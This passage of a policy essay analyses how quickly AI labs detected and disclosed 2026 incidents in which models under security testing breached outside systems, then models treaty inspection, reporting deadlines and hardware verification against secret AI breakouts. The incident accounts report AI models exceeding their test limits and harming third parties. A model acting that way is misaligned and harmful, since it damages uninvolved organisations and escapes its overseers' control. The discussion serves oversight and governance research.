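| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| Test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | Not given | July 30 |
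| Test breaches (Google) | May | July | Not given | September 18 |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after it began, the shortest delay of the four, but the victim noticed first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had also received alerts about related activity on June 27 and July 5. Its staff investigated both, and after the first they advised that the test did not need to stop. Counted from the first alert, OpenAI took 23 days to understand what was happening. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

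Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had published its own. It began searching its records on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Evidence of the earliest incident had been in the logs for 12 to 16 weeks. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Most of this delay occurred because nobody was looking, which a company can fix fairly cheaply.

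Google detected its incidents in July and confirmed them on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). It had told the three affected companies but said it did not have to tell the public (Qazinform, *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*). Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the testing firm Irregular had informed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of the problem in late July. The four companies then disclosed it separately over seven weeks, each choosing when to do so.

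### Twelve weeks to an inbox

The Medicare case is the best documented because Australia's parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to give a day-by-day account. By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, 83 days in all. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days, starting from the American date.

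OpenAI sent its report to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The mailbox attracted hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the ninth day. The agency had planned to contact the institute the following week.

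Nine days would matter little in a breakout lasting a year, but would use up a tenth of one lasting three months. The company had already taken nearly three months before those nine days began.

### What legal deadlines would change

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If there is an imminent public threat, the limit is 24 hours (Brookings). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery can take.

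Suppose a government needs 14 days to act on such notice: five to decide, as long as Services Australia needed to take its portal offline, and nine to stop every copy, as at OpenAI. It would then have to know by day 76 if the breakout time is three months (90 days), or by day 351 if it is a year.

The table shows the days from each event, assuming that the company reports on the last permitted day. For Google, it also assumes discovery at the end of July.

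| Incident | Company discovers it | Notice under a 72-hour rule | Notice under a 15-day rule | By day 76? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Day 9 | Day 12 | Day 24 | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Day 54 | Day 57 | Day 69 | Yes |
| Google | Day 61 to 91 | Day 64 to 94 | Day 76 to 106 | Only if the event was late in May |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | Day 85 to 114 | Day 88 to 117 | Day 100 to 129 | No |

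All four cases would have been reported in time if breakout took a year. If it took three months, OpenAI's notice in the Medicare case would have come a week too late, but a reporting deadline would have brought it in on time. A deadline would not have helped with Anthropic's earliest breach, because the company discovered it after day 76. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would save 12 days, while searching the logs every month could have saved two or three months.

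The existing laws might not have required a report in any case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably fell outside all four. A training run above a treaty's limit would seem to fall outside them too, since it need not injure or deceive anyone.

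A report might also go to a state office instead of the federal government, which would need to act under a treaty. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about their internal use of AI.

### Annual audits

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers. An audit can find a violation that the company has not noticed or admitted, but it can come too late. If a violation began on a random day, the chance of an audit within the first 76 days would be about 20 percent. For a breakout time of a year, with 351 days available, the chance would be 96 percent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the violation and reports it the same day.

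A company that knew the audit date could begin a breakout the day after. The next audit would then come two weeks too late, even for a one-year breakout. Audits can guarantee notice in time only if they are no further apart than the response window, which is 76 days for a three-month breakout. Surprise visits would make the breakout harder to time.

### Companies that mean to cheat

The companies in these incidents had little reason to avoid discovering them. A company that deliberately trained a forbidden model would know about the violation from the first day but would stay silent despite a 72-hour reporting deadline. The government would then depend on auditors, its own inspectors or an employee willing to talk. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which may help more against deliberate cheating than the deadline does.

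Deliberate cheating might be easier to notice in another respect, because a large training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it, whereas Anthropic's breaches involved only six of 141,006 test runs. The 2026 delays are therefore a poor guide to how long such a project could stay secret. They are better evidence of how long a company knows about an incident before a government does, which was a month in the Medicare case even though OpenAI did eventually report it.

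### Proposals for faster notice

Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would require companies to tell the federal government more about their models. Fist and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use of a model was involved. Companies would also send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, without prompting, shows that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This trigger is better suited to breakout time than one based on injury or damage, because the government would learn that a company was getting close to a dangerous model before anyone was hurt.

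Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected events and security failures, even harmless ones, and that officials have the power to investigate. To avoid distracting engineers during an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. This would cause little delay, because the short notice is enough for a government to start responding.

OpenAI published reporting rules on September 16. It aims to publish within six business days if an incident is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Incidents that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. This is the least definite of the three deadlines, although it covers the incidents that outside victims most need to know about.

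Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and follow its research as it happens, could also shorten the time before discovery. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. These voluntary promises do not by themselves give a government any right to the evaluators' findings. The outside reviews of the summer's incidents were slower by design. OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR when it published its account.

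If embedded evaluators searched the logs every week and each search took two days, as Anthropic's did, they would find a recorded violation within nine days. If they told the government at once, even a breakout time of one month would leave a week more than the 14 days needed to act. But if they had to report to the company first and wait for its permission, most of the time saved could be lost. The evaluators would also miss work on computers that the company had not shown them, so a government would still need to know where the chips were.

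Good domestic oversight would make an agreement between states easier to sustain, but the other parties to a treaty would learn of a violation only when the host government told them or their own spies found it. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act as one legal route for passing on reports of violations. It allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A treaty could require its parties to sign these agreements in advance, so that officials would not have to negotiate them during a breakout.

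## Two models of how much time an agreement needs

The incidents of 2026 show how long companies and officials take to learn of a problem, but not how quickly they must learn of one for an agreement between states to hold. Two game-theory models from autumn 2026 address that question. Gan calculates how often inspectors must find cheating for a pause between two rivals to last, and whether the rivals would pay for that much inspection. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines how willingness to comply changes as AGI (AI at human level across most work) seems to get closer.

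### The leader and the follower

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. He measures capability on a scale that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cover the whole scale in 18 months. The agreement stops both countries' progress for 36 months, and the main danger is that the follower secretly resumes while the leader waits.

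Breakout time in this model is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, whether or not the resulting AI is dangerous in itself. At the start of the pause it is 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy.

A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows the effect. Call the gap 100 points. At first the follower closes about 17 points a month, 13 by copying and fewer than 4 by its own research. With half the gap left, it closes about 10 a month. At the end there is nothing left to copy and it closes fewer than 4. The general formula is

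*breakout time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ*

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower copies each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to its own research at the start. Here δ is about 0.13 and *u* about 3.9, which gives 12 months.

In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying closes 10.6 percent of the follower's gap with the leader each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's early progress. Gan chose these figures, which nobody has measured, to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival a few months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

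The response window, *w*, is the breakout time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example the leader restarts instantly, so *w* is also 12 months.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

Gan's pause stops research on more capable AI, but both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause needs to make the same progress as one that starts early, but can make it faster. Its breakout time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

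Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout, so a treaty that set its inspection standard by that gap would fail without warning. Suppose inspectors promise to find any secret programme within a year, which is just fast enough on the treaty's first day. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they will have kept their promise, but the follower will have caught up six weeks before the discovery.

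The window shrinks because the stock of chips grows, so a treaty that stopped that growth would largely stop the shrinking. MIRI's draft allows a cap on chip production, but under AI 2040 Plan A, compute would at first grow faster than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes. He finds that if compute doubled every three months, the agreement in his main example would last until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

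### How much inspection deters cheating

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out whether a country would cheat. Surviving is worth 1 and sole strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, so survival and control together are worth 3. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the benefits, and its risk depends on how many countries are developing AI.

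| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | 20 percent | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10 percent | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40 percent | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20 percent | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating successfully. Without inspection, both therefore race.

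Inspection changes this by making cheating a gamble. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating. If findings come at random, the chance of none during a window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). With that probability the cheat gets 3.2. Otherwise the other country finds out in time and restarts, and the cheat gets the 1.0 of an open race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

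*3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5*

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, so the chance of escaping detection must be no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives *mw* ≥ 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, the temptation to break out, and the deterrence condition is

*m ≥ ξ ÷ w*

Halving the window therefore doubles the inspection needed. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Such a low rate is enough because a party caught cheating loses more than it would have gained by succeeding.

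The threat to restart must also be believable. A leader that discovers cheating can race, which is worth 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6, so it races. With other values the leader might keep waiting, and then no amount of inspection would deter the follower.

### What the two countries will pay

Each country will accept inspection only if inspection takes no more from it than the agreement gives it. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan assumes that inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, the number of findings a month. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month (one every 18 months).

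The two limits are equal when 0.383 ÷ *w* is 0.056, which gives a critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, inspecting enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for inspection | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
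| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No, because a race is worth 1.0 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, a little over halfway through the planned pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race than pay them.

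The date depends heavily on the price of inspection and on how fast the leader can restart.

| Cost of inspection | Instant restart | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At half the cost, the agreement lasts almost to its planned end. After month 31.8 the model no longer applies, because the pause is due to end before a new breakout could succeed. At double the cost, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's breakout time even on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

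In practice, the restart time would include the decision delay. In the main example, each month a government spends arguing about the evidence and rehiring its research teams shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. Deciding on the response in advance would therefore extend the agreement by more than the delay it avoids.

Gan also suggests requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and verifying that it does. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, so they will pay more for it and be less tempted to leave. He estimates that the agreement would then last until month 25.5 if verifying the safety research added nothing to the cost of inspection. Any added cost would make the agreement end sooner, and a 27 percent increase would cancel the whole gain.

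These dates show only when an agreement is possible. Even in the first month, each country will race if it expects the other to.

### Less time between near-equals

Gan varies how much the follower relies on copying while keeping its lag the same. A follower that does most of its own research is harder to pause against than one that copies, even when both are six months behind, because its progress doesn't slow as it catches up. It also benefits more from the growth in chips.

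| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from copying | Breakout time at the start | Breakout time after two years | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never |

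Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If inspection cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for the agreement to start, though it would end within a year.

It is unclear which row best describes China. A six-month lag fits recent estimates for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Zvi's judgment that distillation explains only part of Kimi K3's quality suggests one of the lower rows, but Gan also counts published methods and leaks as copying. A government that planned for the 12-month window would be assuming the most favorable case.

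If the two countries are level, the model has to change, because a country that cheated would be ahead from the first day. Gan instead asks how large a secret lead would have to be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes the 18 months needed to reach the top of the scale, the agreement lasts until month 22.8. Governments would disagree about which threshold is right, and the one that most feared a small lead would refuse to sign.

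The same adjustment matters for cheating by the leader. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to such cheating. If that window also shrinks as the leader adds chips, and 12 months of progress is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 in this case too.

Unequal stakes can shorten or lengthen the agreement, depending on which country they favour. If both sides expect the leader to win 55 percent of the control in an open race, rather than half, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat. The agreement then ends at month 10.8, and at 60 percent it ends at month 2.9. If they expect the leader to win 45 percent, the follower has less reason to cheat and the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

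### Deterrence is not prevention

When inspection is just enough to deter cheating, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Deterrence depends on whether the follower thinks cheating is worthwhile, so it can fail if the other parties misjudge the follower's incentives. For example, if the follower valued strategic control at 5 instead of 4, deterrence would require about 29 percent more inspection under Gan's formula. A treaty designed for the lower value would leave this follower with a reason to cheat and a better than even chance of success.

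Preventing a breakout requires much more inspection. To keep the chance of success below a ceiling β, inspectors need

*m ≥ ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ w*

For a ceiling of 5 percent, the logarithm is about 3. Dividing by 12 months gives 0.25 findings a month, or one every four months.

| Purpose of inspection, with a 12-month window | Findings a month | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
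| Enough to deter | 0.032 | 68 percent | 0.9 |
| The most both countries will pay for | 0.056 | 51 percent | 1.5 |
| Enough to keep success at 5 percent | 0.25 | 5 percent | 6.7 |

Meeting the 5 percent ceiling costs about four and a half times what the agreement is worth to either country. After two years, when the window is 5.74 months, meeting it would take 0.52 findings a month and cost more than nine times what the agreement is worth. Companies in 2026 took between nine days and about four months to find their own incidents. That would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but nobody was hiding those incidents.

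Whether the gap matters depends on what a successful breakout would do. In Gan's example, a breakout by one side alone raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. A government that accepted this estimate might be content with deterrence. Readers who agree with MIRI that a single successful breakout could kill everyone cannot accept a 51 percent chance of one, or probably even a 5 percent chance.

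Force is of limited help here. The prevention formula has no term for punishment, because a government can punish only the cheating it finds. If the threat of a strike cut the value of being caught from 1.0 to zero, deterrence would need about a third less inspection, but with that little inspection 78 percent of attempted breakouts would succeed. A harsher penalty makes an attempt less likely, but if governments use it to spend less on inspectors, any attempt is more likely to succeed.

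Force could still narrow the gap in two ways. First, a finding in Gan's model is useless if it comes after the follower has drawn level. If a strike could still destroy the programme at that stage, the window would be longer than Gan assumes. Second, a government could strike on suspicion, before any finding, but this has the same false-alarm problem as mutual sabotage. Gan avoids that problem by assuming that every finding is true.

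Custody addresses the gap more directly, mainly through detection. If most chips are under joint guard, a violator has to seize them, and the other side would know within days. Detection that fast is equivalent to several findings a month, far above the 0.25 needed. Lengthening the breakout time helps less in this model. Taking away three quarters of the chips a secret programme could use would halve the speed of its own research, but it could still copy from others. In the simplified version, this would raise its breakout time from 12 months to about 16 and, with the most inspection both countries will pay for, lower its chance of success from 51 to 40 percent.

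Custody also cannot cover undiscovered chips. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow if used equally well. Plan A expects its inspectors to miss 1.5 percent of the world's chips, so even a very successful search could leave enough for this breakout. The treaty would therefore have to limit copying too. Gan estimates that halving the rate of copying would add about three months to the breakout time, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would add a month and a half.

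### How much depends on the assumed values

Gan did not measure the values in his example, and says that no evidence guides his choice of values for survival and control. The shape of the result depends less on these values than the date does. If AI at full speed took 36 months to cover the scale instead of 18, the agreement would end at month 19.1, almost exactly as before. But different assumed risks of catastrophe would change the answer completely.

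His own simulation of AI development produces far more extreme risks than the game does. A race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, against 2.3 percent for a full 36-month joint pause. A leader that discovered cheating would therefore rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the agreement is worth so little that it ends within days.

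The simulated benefit of a long pause also depends on the strong assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale somehow ends the danger from the other. With that assumption, a 24-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent, but without the assumption, the risk under the same pause is still 79 percent.

Other writers doubt that governments would be so tempted to cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *The Selfish Moratorium* presents a model in which losing control of a superintelligence can hurt a country more than winning the race would help it, because an uncontrolled AI threatens its developer as well as the rival. In Gan's game, if a government believed that a lone dash carried a risk of catastrophe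 above 34 percent instead of 20, it would value even a successful breakout less than the pause and would comply without inspectors. Enforcement could then consist largely of convincing governments of the danger, although one sceptical government would be enough to bring back the temptation to cheat.

The model also assumes, questionably, that being overtaken at the old frontier is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. If all that mattered was reaching the top first, this breakout would fail even though nobody detected it. The window matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack.

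Finally, a country that discovers cheating in Gan's game can restart the race but cannot use force. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the same two countries but lets them sabotage each other. In its simplest version, played once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Gan's game may therefore understate the risk that an agreement ends in conflict, since a government that can sabotage its rival might do so instead of only restarting the race.

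### Why punishment weakens as AGI approaches

Gan studies one decision at a time, while RAND models a relationship that continues until AGI arrives. In the first stage of RAND's model, each state chooses how much more closely to supervise its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. In the second, the states choose in every period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, and they cannot observe each other's compliance directly.

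Repetition normally helps rivals cooperate, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation in every later period. This threat weakens as fewer periods remain. Suppose that cheating gains a state six units and takes two months to discover, and that the state then loses one unit a month until AGI arrives. With two years to go, it would lose 22 units, so it complies. With eight months to go, it would lose exactly what it gained. With four months to go, it would lose only two units, so cheating would leave it four units better off.

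Better inspection can't always deter a violation. Even if the other parties discovered it on the first day, a state four months from AGI would lose four units and gain six. In Gan's model, by contrast, more frequent findings can always make up for a shorter window, though this has drawbacks. According to RAND, punishment before AGI arrives is no longer enough when a state is close to it, and only measures that affect what the state gets afterwards may still deter it.

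The threat of punishment depends on how near the states believe AGI is. A pause that both sides trust would delay AGI and so preserve time to punish violations. A rumour of a breakthrough could do the opposite by persuading each government that little time is left and that its rival believes the same. RAND therefore advises states to agree well in advance on measures for the period after AGI, while ordinary punishment can still enforce them.

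It is hard to see what those measures would be. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by cheating should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would then know how humanity wanted it to treat the people who had built it in breach of a treaty. Such an agreement would be easy to declare, but it works only if an AI trained by the violator takes the other side's view, and the violator would have strong reason to train it not to.

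Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating by itself, but RAND finds that it is not enough to stop a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. Deterring that state requires detection, which depends on the first stage of the game. A government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove its compliance to others. RAND therefore wants states to treat chip registers, licences, audits and incident reports as part of their national security.

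The state that finds openness more costly determines whether an agreement is possible, so RAND suggests that the rival state consider helping it build the necessary institutions. Gan's numbers support the idea. If inspection costs one country 54 per unit of *m* and the other 27, deterring a breakout at the start costs the first about 1.7 and the second about 0.9. The agreement is worth 1.5 to each, so the first would refuse. But their combined cost of 2.6 is less than their combined gain of 3.0, and both would benefit if the second country paid 0.3 of the first's cost.

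Even then, doubt can prevent an agreement, because a state has little reason to open its industry to inspection if it suspects its rival never will. RAND proposes building the means of verification first, so that restraint is at least possible. A state can begin this on its own, since most of the institutions are useful at home.

### The cost of being watched

Closer inspection can also weaken the inspected country, because the access inspectors need to see whether it is complying can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. An article in War on the Rocks draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this conflict to explain why arms control is rare.

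The conflict is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from outside, so inspecting them reveals little else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. AI falls in between, because a big data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but the same chips may train a chatbot, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratory organises research.

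Gan's game includes the resources that inspection uses up but not this security cost. Adding it could rule out an agreement. If the secrets that inspection exposed were worth as much to each country as the inspection itself cost, the total cost would double, and his agreement would never start. A government that took the 5 percent ceiling seriously would need about eight times as much inspection as deterrence requires, and would presumably reveal far more.

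Engineers may be able to verify compliance without revealing the inspected country's secrets. War on the Rocks proposes letting that country check what data the monitors collect, keep and pass on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Chips could also report on their own use, but each side would then have to trust hardware that its rival may have built or altered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a country had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10 percent, and the paper warns that even a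 few altered devices might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

Better technology may not lower the total cost of inspection, because the AI that detects a forbidden training run can also uncover secrets in harmless-looking records. Compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing supply is. If better analysis halved the cost of inspection in Gan's example but exposed secrets worth as much as the saving, the agreement would still end at month 18.9. Governments would also have to consider what a rival could learn years later by analyzing its saved records with a more capable AI.
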